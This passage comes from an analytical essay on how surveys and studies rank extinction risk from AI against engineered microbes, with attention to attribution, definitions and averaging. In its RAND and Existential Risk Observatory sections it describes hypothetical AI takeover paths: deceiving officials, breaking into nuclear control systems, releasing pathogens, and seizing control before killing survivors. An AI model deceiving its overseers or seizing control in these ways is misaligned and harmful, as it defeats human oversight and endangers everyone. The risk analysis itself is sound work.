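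The pattern could mean that writers give their highest estimates to risks where nobody can refute them. But new technologies would be the hardest dangers to check even if they really were the worst, because there has been no time to study them or build defences. Thorstad's complaint is a good reason to distrust the size of Ord's numbers for AI and microbes, but it can't show that the true numbers are small.

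### RAND tries to describe an extinction by AI

In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. Then they tried to disprove it by considering how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

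The team considered three ways an AI could get nuclear weapons used: a government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people in charge, or it might break into the control systems. Even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it couldn't target everyone directly. The fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

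This is the best-supported of the three findings, because it rests mostly on physical quantities such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland. It is still not quite settled, because RAND's own *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* had stated a year earlier that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in human extinction.

**Pathogens.** A single disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100%, and that an AI could spread them quickly worldwide. The AI's main difficulty would be finding and killing communities that had isolated themselves, after the pandemic had also killed the people who kept power stations and data centres running. The team could neither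 show that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length.

Geoengineering could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live, whereas ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, even if people had to move to the poles. Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could be enough to make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and accepted that it might disprove their hypothesis.

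Heat from the gases would reach even the remote islands where people could survive most pandemics, and nobody would have to find them there. But somebody would have to make the gases in enormous quantities without being noticed, and the team admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute. The method these researchers found most convincing needs neither a hostile AI nor a microbe, yet the surveys had no category for it after two decades of rankings.

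Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods: the goal of killing everyone, control over the relevant machinery, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without them. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to his article's subtitle, "a little math" shows that extinction wouldn't be easy. The study supports that conclusion, but it gives much less support for putting the risk at zero, and it doesn't estimate a probability.

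The study also has a weakness that its own team pointed out. A capable enemy could combine methods. If it could fire nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, its pathogen would not have to kill more than 99% of people. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction could follow even an attack that left enough people to rebuild.

### Control first and extinction later

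The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied to Vermeer a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had no reason to suppose a superhuman AI would stick to the three methods its researchers could think of. More importantly, it argued that an AI wouldn't need to kill many people to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

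The Observatory's argument avoids most of the difficulties that Vermeer's team found, provided that the AI takes control and keeps it. The AI would then have centuries to reach every island and bunker.

The Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam is good evidence that governments can give up long before their people are dead, but poor evidence that an AI could make them do so. The Germans had an army in the country and human officials to run it afterwards, yet other countries drove them out five years later. An AI would have to defeat every country that might intervene, and either maintain its own machines or find people willing to do it. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hire people or manipulate what the public believes, but concedes that all of this is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

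The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can coordinate, but they depended on computers and electricity that people maintained. There is a coherent argument that an AI could keep killing people after the first disaster, but so far nobody has evidence that one could run a power grid, a chip factory and a supply of spare parts after its human workers had died or turned against it.

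The biological equivalent is an organism that stays in the environment after the epidemic, as mirror bacteria might. Experiments on individual mirror molecules give this idea somewhat better support, but a whole organism that keeps killing people is as untested as an AI that can survive without us.

### What the 2025 review found credible

Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed how each danger could kill everyone and how likely that is. He found much more support for most human-made dangers as parts of a chain of disasters than as sole causes of extinction.

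| Danger | As the sole cause of extinction | As a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely, with no credible account of how | Plausible |
| Engineered microbes | Not ruled out, but published estimates range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 | Perhaps the most plausible role |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely | Would severely weaken the response to other threats |
| Climate change | Disputed | Could make other threats worse |
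| Other environmental damage | Implausible | Would leave civilisation less resilient |
| AI | Loss of control is the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, though many leading researchers think it highly unlikely | Could escalate wars or speed up dangerous biology |
| Technologies not yet invented | Plausibly the greatest direct risk | – |

The geological record gives some support to this emphasis on combinations. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions in India. The extinction at the end of the Permian period combined warming with oceans that had turned acidic and lost their oxygen. Disease has rarely wiped out a species, even when combined with other causes, and it contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Today, a disaster that cut off power and food would quickly make cities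 uninhabitable. Ó hÉigeartaigh still considers total extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together.

In the conclusion of his review, Ó hÉigeartaigh gives nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation, but not AI, as examples of threats whose ability to cause extinction is unclear. This fits the usual ranking of AI above microbes only loosely, because he links loss of control over AI to extinction based on what the scenario involves, and reports that its likelihood is controversial.

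He also declines to rank the dangers. He writes that robust likelihoods are not possible for biological agents, and he thinks Ord's figures include some guesswork. He comes closest to a ranking when he suggests that technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk. That would put both AI and engineered microbes below a category for which nobody can have specific evidence.

The review describes better evidence about the risk from particle colliders, because cosmic rays have long been colliding at much higher energies without destroying the Earth. Some people had feared that colliders might do so, by creating a black hole or in some other way, and published estimates of the chance ran from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. There is no comparable evidence from nature about the danger of a superhuman AI or a mirror bacterium.

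### Why RAND's 2024 team would not compare probabilities

RAND's 2024 assessment declined on principle to rank its six hazards by probability. It judged the evidence too sparse, and asking experts for numbers unlikely to help with dangers that are very new or poorly understood. Even good numbers would have come from such different kinds of evidence that putting them in one column "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Geologists can estimate from past eruptions that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%, and for AI the assessment found little data and little rigorous modelling.

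Instead, the team described how each hazard might unfold and compared how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence was. A government can use this to see where research is most needed. It is less helpful to an official who has to divide a budget between AI and microbes next year. That official will have to judge which danger is more likely, and others can't check the judgment unless it is written down as a number.

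The team's caution applies to the sceptics as well. It had low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe might turn into extinction, and added that low confidence in an outcome doesn't mean the outcome is improbable. A sceptic can fairly cite the assessment against Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI, but would need evidence that the team didn't find to replace that estimate with 1 in 10,000.

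## Can AI and engineered microbes be counted separately?

Some of the disasters that forecasters worry about most belong under both headings. Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. Forecasters could count this as extinction by engineered microbes, because people died of a disease, or as extinction by AI, because the group could never have designed the virus alone. If an AI system released the virus on its own initiative, most people would blame the AI, but the deaths would still look like a pandemic. RAND's researchers treated pathogens as one way an AI might cause extinction, whereas most surveys list them as a separate cause.

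### Three ways to count the same deaths

Counting by means puts each death under whatever physically caused it. Counting by decision-maker puts a death under AI only if an AI system chose to kill, and otherwise under the weapon that people used. Counting by necessary condition puts a death under every cause it depended on, so one disaster can appear twice.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the chance that humanity ends this century in each of five ways.

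| Invented scenario | Chance per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| People release a microbe they made without AI | 1 |
| People release a microbe they could not have made without AI | 6 |
| An AI system releases a microbe | 3 |
| An AI system kills everyone without using microbes | 2 |
| People fight a nuclear war | 3 |

The total is 15 in 1,000, and the three rules divide it up like this:

| Counting rule | AI | Microbes | Nuclear war | Order |
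|---|---|---|---|---|
| By means | 2 | 10 | 3 | Microbes, nuclear war, AI |
| By decision-maker | 5 | 7 | 3 | Microbes, AI, nuclear war |
| By necessary condition | 11 | 10 | 3 | AI, microbes, nuclear war |

AI moves from last place to first in this example, even though everyone agrees on every probability. Counting by necessary condition makes the totals add up to 24, because it counts nine of the 15 chances under both AI and microbes. It also requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. An AI system determined to kill everyone might have found another way without a microbe to release. In that case, microbes weren't necessary to those three chances, and their total falls from 10 to 7.

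The best rule depends on what someone wants to know. A health ministry deciding how many masks to store needs the count by means, since a mask works the same way whoever released the virus. An AI company trying to keep its systems under control learns more from the count by decision-maker. A government that wants to know how much safer the world would be without advanced AI needs the count by necessary condition.

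### How the surveys handled the overlap

The 2008 Oxford survey mixed two of these rules. Respondents estimated the total killed by superintelligent AI, which is a decision-maker, and the number killed in the biggest engineered pandemic, which is a means. A plague released by a superintelligent AI fits both categories. Ord's "unaligned AI" category comes closest to counting by decision-maker, so he would presumably count a virus that terrorists designed with an obedient AI as an engineered pandemic.

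In the 2022 tournament, some forecasters had disease in mind when they answered the questions about AI. Hadshar's list of methods that the teams thought an AI might use includes biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. One team reported that many forecasters had mentioned a "super pathogen" that an AI might develop or release, by accident or on purpose. The tournament's figure for AI therefore includes some risk from disease. The organisers collected no reasons for the answers about engineered pathogens, so it is unknown whether the same people also counted such a plague there.

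The biological experts may well have included attacks by an AI acting alone in their overall estimates for pathogens. Williams offers this as one possible reason why those estimates were so much higher than the superforecasters', although the two groups largely agreed about laboratory escapes and biological weapons. The weapons questions covered attacks by states and by "non-state actors", which the organisers defined as people or organisations with no official link to a government. An AI acting alone arguably fits neither category, so a forecaster could include its attack only in the overall figure.

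The overlap would have to be large to reverse the order. The superforecasters gave 0.38% to extinction by AI and 0.01% to extinction by engineered pathogens. If no plague was counted twice, counting by means would put microbes first only if an AI used them in about half of the cases behind the 0.38%. For the specialists, who gave 3% to AI and 1% to pathogens, the share would have to be more than a third, which isn't far-fetched given how often writers on AI mention engineered disease as a weapon. Counting by decision-maker would widen AI's lead. If half of the biological experts' 1% came from plagues that an AI released, and the AI experts had left those out of their own figure, AI would lead by 3.5% to 0.5%.

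People may never agree on whether an outbreak began in a laboratory, as with Covid-19, so the organisers planned to ask a panel of experts. If the panel thought there was a 30% chance of a laboratory escape, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. Researchers could split a disaster between AI and microbes in a similar way, but the panel's 30% is a measure of uncertainty about a fact. People who know exactly how a virus was made can still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the AI that helped.

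A 2021 survey of researchers who study the risks of AI used a much broader definition. It counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. This included cases in which AI was only a contributing factor, as long as the catastrophe would not have happened without it. A reader pointed out that the definition seemed to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, had one been built. The survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but accepted that respondents might not have realised this. An asteroid strike could also count if a better AI would have deflected the asteroid. A high estimate under this definition is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous AI systems are.

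### Sums that do not match their totals

If every possible extinction had exactly one listed cause, a person's probabilities for the separate causes would add up to their probability of extinction from any cause. Published figures seldom do. Ord's come fairly close, adding up to 19% against a stated total of 1 in 6, or about 17%.

The eight extinction medians in the 2008 survey add up to 17.6%, close to the respondents' median of 19% for extinction from any cause. The match is partly luck, because "all wars" (4%) overlaps with nuclear war (1%). The higher figure for all wars suggests that respondents also saw some chance of a war ending humanity with other weapons, presumably nanotechnology or microbes, which have their own rows too. Without "all wars", the sum is 13.6%.

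The 2008 list also left out some dangers. When Sandberg and Bostrom invited respondents to add others, several named a totalitarian world government, climate disasters or a shortage of resources, and others mentioned asteroids and physics experiments. Leaving out dangers makes the sum too low, while double counting makes it too high, and in 2008 the two errors happened to mostly cancel out.

The superforecasters' 2022 medians for catastrophe by 2100 add up to about 8% across the five causes, most of the 9.05% they gave to catastrophe from any cause. For extinction by 2100, the same five causes add up to only about half of the 1% total. The gap is proportionally larger for extinction by 2050, where AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease add up to 0.04% and the total is 0.3%. The organisers didn't ask about pathogens for that date, but adding the superforecasters' entire pathogen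 figure for 2100 would raise the sum only to 0.05%.

Medians can behave like this even when every forecaster's arithmetic is perfect. Here are three invented forecasters who each worry about a different danger:

| Invented forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Microbes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Emil | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Farah | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
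| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The separate medians add up to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. On each question, the median doesn't reflect the high estimate from the one person who is seriously worried, but everyone's total includes the risk they are seriously worried about. If Dana had given the highest estimate on every question and Farah the lowest, the separate medians would have added up exactly to the median total.

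The real forecasters were probably somewhere in between, since those who worried most about one danger tended to worry more about the others too. Some of the gap may therefore come from dangers outside the list, or from people who never checked their total against its parts. According to Hadshar, the organisers asked for the total separately rather than calculating it from the answers on individual causes. Unpacking bias can't explain the gap, because it would make the parts add up to more than the whole.

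The missing half is larger than the figure for AI, so if all of it came from a single cause that the organisers left out, that cause would rank first. It more likely comes from several smaller risks and from the fact that medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, but only the individual forecasters' answers could settle this.

### How much AI changes the danger from microbes

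How much the overlap matters depends on how much AI helps people who want to make a dangerous microbe. Researchers have studied this by asking experts for forecasts and by watching beginners try laboratory work.

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

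On these figures, about four in five of the epidemics in a world with such an AI would depend on the AI. Counting by necessary condition would therefore put those epidemics under AI as well as under microbes, though nobody investigating a particular epidemic could be sure that it was one of them. The true share might be higher, since the experts' 0.3% already allowed for some chance that AI would become this capable by 2028.

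AI's share of the risk would change considerably with safeguards, including laws about buying DNA. The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies made their safety restrictions hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. AI would then account for about a quarter of the risk.

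*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a similar estimate based on a model. It puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus and plan an attack. The increase would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That is less than a five-hundredth of the 800 million deaths in a catastrophe.

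These estimates assume that AI gives real help, but the best direct test found much less than most people expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

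A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, and with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it to 2.6 times what it would have been. There were some signs that AI helped. The people with AI got further through almost every stage of the work, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though they couldn't rule out no benefit at all. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

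Novices did far better with AI when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. The two experiments suggest that AI supplied knowledge much more readily than practical skill. This supports both Esvelt's prediction that many more people will soon have the information to cause a pandemic and the doubt about whether they could use it.

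Forecasters found the laboratory result only mildly reassuring. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to guess the outcome before they learned it. The median guess was that 27% of the people with AI would succeed, five times the real figure. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their answer. They said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it in a repeat of the trial.

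Parry and colleagues' starting figure of 0.3% is a little odd. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the test in the earlier study, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the experts in that study had been right about what this would mean, later forecasts should have been nearer 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed different people after o3 had passed the test, and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Their figure still matched the 0.3% that the earlier experts had given before taking the test into account. Perhaps the later group hadn't heard about the result, or thought that success on a written test had little to do with making a virus, which is roughly what the laboratory trial then found.

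The systems in that trial are now more than a year old, so its result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. It also can't show how AI affects the risk of extinction. All the forecasts described here use a threshold of about 100,000 deaths, or one person in 80,000, and a virus that already exists could cause an epidemic of that size. A microbe that could kill everyone would probably have to be new. AI might matter much more in making one, because no human biologist can do it, so a beginner's lack of practical skill is not the main obstacle. Nobody has measured this, and there are good reasons not to run the experiment.

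### Whether to rank single causes at all

Some researchers think the trouble with counting shows that the question is wrong, because a list of hazards, such as viruses and wars, leaves out the weaknesses that determine how much damage each one does. They study the world as one connected system. A single container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Trade and travel links help people cope with small shocks, because a country with a bad harvest can import food, but the same links can spread a large shock everywhere. The yearly number of air passengers doubled between 2000 and 2019, which made every new infectious disease more dangerous without changing any microbe.

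Kareiva and Carranza, in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse* (2018), reach a similar conclusion about the environment. They examined nine proposed limits on how much people can safely alter the planet and thought that six, including those on species loss and chemical pollution, were unlikely to threaten civilisation. The other three, climate change, fresh water supply and ocean acidity, worried them because the changes can reinforce themselves, take a long time to show their effects and make one another worse. They think experts are least likely to foresee dangers of this kind, since each expert tends to study one part of the system.

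Kareiva and Carranza were writing about the end of civilisation as we know it, even in a single region, and they called the probability of an apocalypse "vanishingly small". They also began by judging each limit separately, which shows that ranking single causes can be a useful step towards studying combinations. The Guardian reports that, in a survey of 222 scientists from 52 countries, more than a third thought the survey's five types of crisis could worsen one another in ways that might lead to "global systemic collapse". Many people could survive such a collapse, so the survey, like Kareiva and Carranza's work, is limited as evidence about extinction.

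Combinations can still make a ranking of single causes misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an engineered microbe has a 2 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity by itself this century. Nuclear war has no chance of doing so alone, but there is a further 8 in 10,000 chance that a war and a microbe together kill everyone, because the war destroys the hospitals and governments that would have contained the disease. A list of sole causes would put nuclear war at zero, even though preventing it would cut the total risk from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Preventing the microbe would cut the risk only a little more, to zero.

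The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify extreme measures, such as pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian rule. A ranking that puts one danger far above the rest could make such measures easier to defend. This is a reason to be careful about how officials use rankings, but it doesn't make any particular ranking wrong.

The usual reply to these objections is that somebody still has to decide where the money goes, and any budget implies a ranking, even if nobody writes it down. A finance ministry can't fund "the global system", and a research council with a hundred places for new scientists has to choose between virologists and computer scientists. Participants in the 2022 tournament divided money and researchers among the dangers despite disagreeing enormously about the probabilities.

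The ministry, though, needs to rank possible actions, and that ranking can differ from the ranking of causes. As Hadshar points out, if nothing could reduce the risk from AI, its size would make no difference to how people should spend their money. In the invented example, stopping the microbe removes slightly more risk than preventing the war, but if it cost twice as much, preventing the war would be the better use of a limited budget. Some measures also work whichever cause the deaths are counted under. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, could stop a terrorist working alone, a terrorist with an AI assistant or an AI system placing the order itself.

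## How definitions, answer scales and averages change the numbers

Two forecasters who agree on which deaths to attribute to AI and which to microbes can still publish numbers that differ a hundredfold, because they answered different questions. Researchers add further differences when they choose an answer scale and an averaging method. Some of these choices raise or lower the estimates for every cause together and don't change the ranking, but others can reverse it.

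### Six estimates of the danger from disease

Williams lists six estimates of how likely disease is to end humanity or come close to it:

| Source | Outcome and deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% |
| 2008 Oxford survey | Extinction by 2100 | 2.05% |
| Biological experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction (under 5,000 people alive) by 2100 | 1.01% |
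| Metaculus, 2021 | Population falls by more than 95% by 2100 | 0.17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction (under 5,000 people alive) by 2100 | 0.012% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Infinite impact by 2115 | 0.01% |

The figures from the 2008 survey and the tournament combine engineered microbes with natural disease, while those from Ord and from Pamlin and Armstrong cover only engineered microbes. Including natural disease makes little difference except in the superforecasters' figure, where it accounts for about a seventh of the total.

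Ord's figure should be higher than the biological experts' because it includes existential catastrophes that leave people alive and covers twenty more years. It is only about three times theirs, so Ord and the experts may not disagree at all.

If Metaculus and the experts had answered the same question, the gap between their figures would have been at least as wide and probably wider. Metaculus forecast a 95% fall in population, which could leave 400 million people alive, while the experts forecast extinction. Every extinction would also count as such a fall, so a consistent forecaster can't give the fall a lower probability than extinction. Yet the Metaculus figure for the fall is only a sixth of the experts' figure for extinction. The superforecasters, on the other hand, could agree with Metaculus entirely if they thought that about one such collapse in 14 would end in extinction.

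Definitions can't explain the whole range. Ord's figure is 330 times Pamlin and Armstrong's, the widest gap in the table, even though the two estimates cover fairly similar outcomes and their deadlines are only five years apart. Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholders, so their low figure is weak evidence against Ord's, but the gap clearly comes from judgement rather than wording.

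Ord and the superforecasters both rank AI first, but a writer who takes one number from each source can make either AI or engineered pathogens look far worse than the other. Ord's 10% for AI is 1,000 times the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pathogens, while his 3.3% for engineered pandemics is about nine times their 0.38% for AI.

### Converting estimates to a yearly rate

Analysts can remove the difference in deadlines by converting each estimate to a yearly rate. If the chance of disaster is *r* every year, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*. The chance *P* of a disaster at some point in those years is whatever remains, so

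*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

For Ord's estimate, *P* is 0.033 and *T* is 100 years, so the yearly rate is 1 − 0.967^(1/100), or 0.034% (about 1 in 3,000). For the biological experts, *P* is 0.0101. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, counted 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. Using 78 years for *T* gives a yearly rate of 1 − 0.9899^(1/78), or 0.013% (about 1 in 7,700).

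The conversion reduces the ratio of Ord's estimate to the experts' from 3.3 to 2.6, so his extra years explain only a small part of the gap. The rest would disappear if about four in ten of the existential catastrophes Ord had in mind killed everyone.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is a poor assumption for AI. Spread evenly, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI before 2100 would be about 0.005% a year, or 0.04% by the end of 2030. They actually gave 0.0001% for 2030, about 400 times lower, because they expected nearly all the danger to come later. Ranking causes for the next few years by the average rate would make the risk from AI five times that from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put it at a tenth. Extending their forecast to 2120 at the same average rate would probably make the danger from AI look too small.

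Conversion never changes the order of causes that share a deadline, because a higher *P* always gives a higher *r*, but it can change the order when deadlines differ. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more, according to a database of such estimates that Michael Aird compiled in 2020. At a constant rate, that is at least about 7% a century. The 2008 survey's figure of 19% by 2100 is smaller than Leslie's 30%, but it converts to about 20% a century. The smallest of the three figures, 0.3–0.4% a year from another writer, Wells, converts to about 30% a century.

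Aird converted eight estimates of the total risk in this way and got an average of 18% a century. The average is hard to interpret because the conversion puts the estimates on the same timescale but can't make them refer to the same outcome. One of the eight is Rees's estimate that civilisation has an even chance of surviving, while others are about extinction or existential catastrophe.

A yearly risk can also look misleadingly small beside a risk for a whole century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%. If the risk were the same every year, it would add up to 21% over 78 years, compared with the 1.01% that the tournament's biological experts gave to extinction by 2100. The epidemic is also a far smaller disaster than extinction, with a threshold of 100,000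 deaths.

Copying errors can distort the numbers as much as any of these differences. According to Aird's database, James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of *The Precipice*, put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over a century. The database lists his estimate for unaligned AI as 0.05%, which is 250 times his pandemic figure. Hadshar lists it as 0.0005%, which is only 2.5 times that figure. Somebody probably misread the fraction 0.0005, equal to 0.05%, as a percentage. Aird seems to have made the same mistake with Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology, which appears in the database as 0.0001% instead of 0.01%.

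### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute also put its questions to 912 members of the public, all college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the tournament experts' 6% and 3%.

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of how likely various things are. These ran from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) to a death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X" for each risk. Their answers were far lower:

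| Outcome by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |
| AI as a share of the total | 40% | 50% | – |

The two estimates fell by similar factors, so AI's share of the total hardly changed. This suggests that people can hold a fairly steady view of how dangers compare while having almost no idea what number to attach to each. The result is encouraging for using surveys to rank dangers, but terrible for using them to measure how much danger humanity is in.

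This is still only limited evidence about rankings, because it compares AI with the total and includes no figure for microbes. If AI made up half of the total, no other single cause could be larger, but at 40% another cause could make up as much as 60%. The share may also have stayed steady because people chose a number for extinction from any cause and then halved it, or nearly halved it, to get a number for AI. They could do this on any scale and produce much the same share without comparing AI with any other cause.

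Lower answers aren't necessarily better. According to Aird's database, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next hundred years. The graduates' 1 in 15 million covers every cause together, including nuclear war, yet it is lower than Ord's figure for asteroids and comets alone, one of the few dangers astronomers can measure. Many people who write "1 in 15 million", like many who write "5%", probably mean only that extinction is very unlikely.

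Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued about what had caused the fall. One blamed the percentage scale. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may choose a number near the bottom of that range and think it low enough. Odds such as "1 in a million" make tiny chances easier to express, because people usually see them used for lotteries and other rare events. To give 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067%.

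Another reader thought the examples mattered more, because a person who has just read about the chances of lightning or of a newborn becoming president may choose a similarly small number. The institute had changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so its results can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, this reader proposed showing one group rare events with their chances as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group fairly common events with their chances as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a death in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples were responsible, the group that saw rare events would give much lower answers despite using percentages.

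Only the graduates took part in the follow-up, so nobody knows how far the experts' and superforecasters' numbers would have fallen. An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already formed an opinion and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament's data give some support for this. The lowest answer above zero for extinction by AI was about 1 in 100 billion, so at least one participant was willing to give an answer far below 1%.

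The reader who blamed the percentage scale accepted that the effect would probably be smaller, but said it could still be enormous. If the superforecasters' estimate for AI fell a thousandfold and the experts' fell ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The gap between the two groups would almost vanish, and the superforecasters would be slightly more worried than the experts. Nothing suggests that this would happen, but until somebody tests a different scale, the one the experts used could explain much of the size of their estimates.

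The surveys of AI researchers have a similar problem, because AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among several possible outcomes of advanced AI. Anyone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would have had to enter 0.0001% and make the other answers add up to 99.9999%. Many would presumably round to zero or 1%.

Three months before the tournament opened, its designers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasters need answer options that let them distinguish between very small probabilities. They also recommended having participants practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where they could learn from their mistakes.

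After the tournament, the institute announced in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it planned to find and test better ways of asking about unlikely events. It said that people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but often treat it as much larger than it is when asked to think about it. Asking about extinction makes people think about it, so even a carefully worded question could raise their estimates. It would probably raise them for every cause on the list, though perhaps by more for causes that people could picture vividly.

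### Medians, means and geometric means

Besides the median, researchers can combine the answers using the mean, which is the total divided by the number of people, or the geometric mean. The geometric mean of five answers is the fifth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. For example, the geometric mean of 0.01% and 1% is 0.1%, while their ordinary mean is about 0.5%.

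Here are five invented forecasters and their estimates of the chance of extinction this century:

| Invented forecaster | AI | Microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Hugo | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Ines | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Jonas | 10% | 0.5% |
| Kemi | 10% | 0.5% |
| **Median** | **0.1%** | **0.2%** |
| **Mean** | **4.0%** | **0.3%** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.40%** | **0.25%** |

Microbes rank first on the median, as they do for three of the five forecasters. AI ranks first on the mean, by a factor of 13, because Jonas and Kemi account for almost all of the AI total. AI also ranks first on the geometric mean, but only narrowly.

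Now suppose that Gita lowers her estimate for AI from 0.01% to 0.0001%. The median stays the same and the mean barely changes. But the geometric mean for AI falls from 0.40% to 0.16%, which puts microbes ahead, even though Gita's estimate changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

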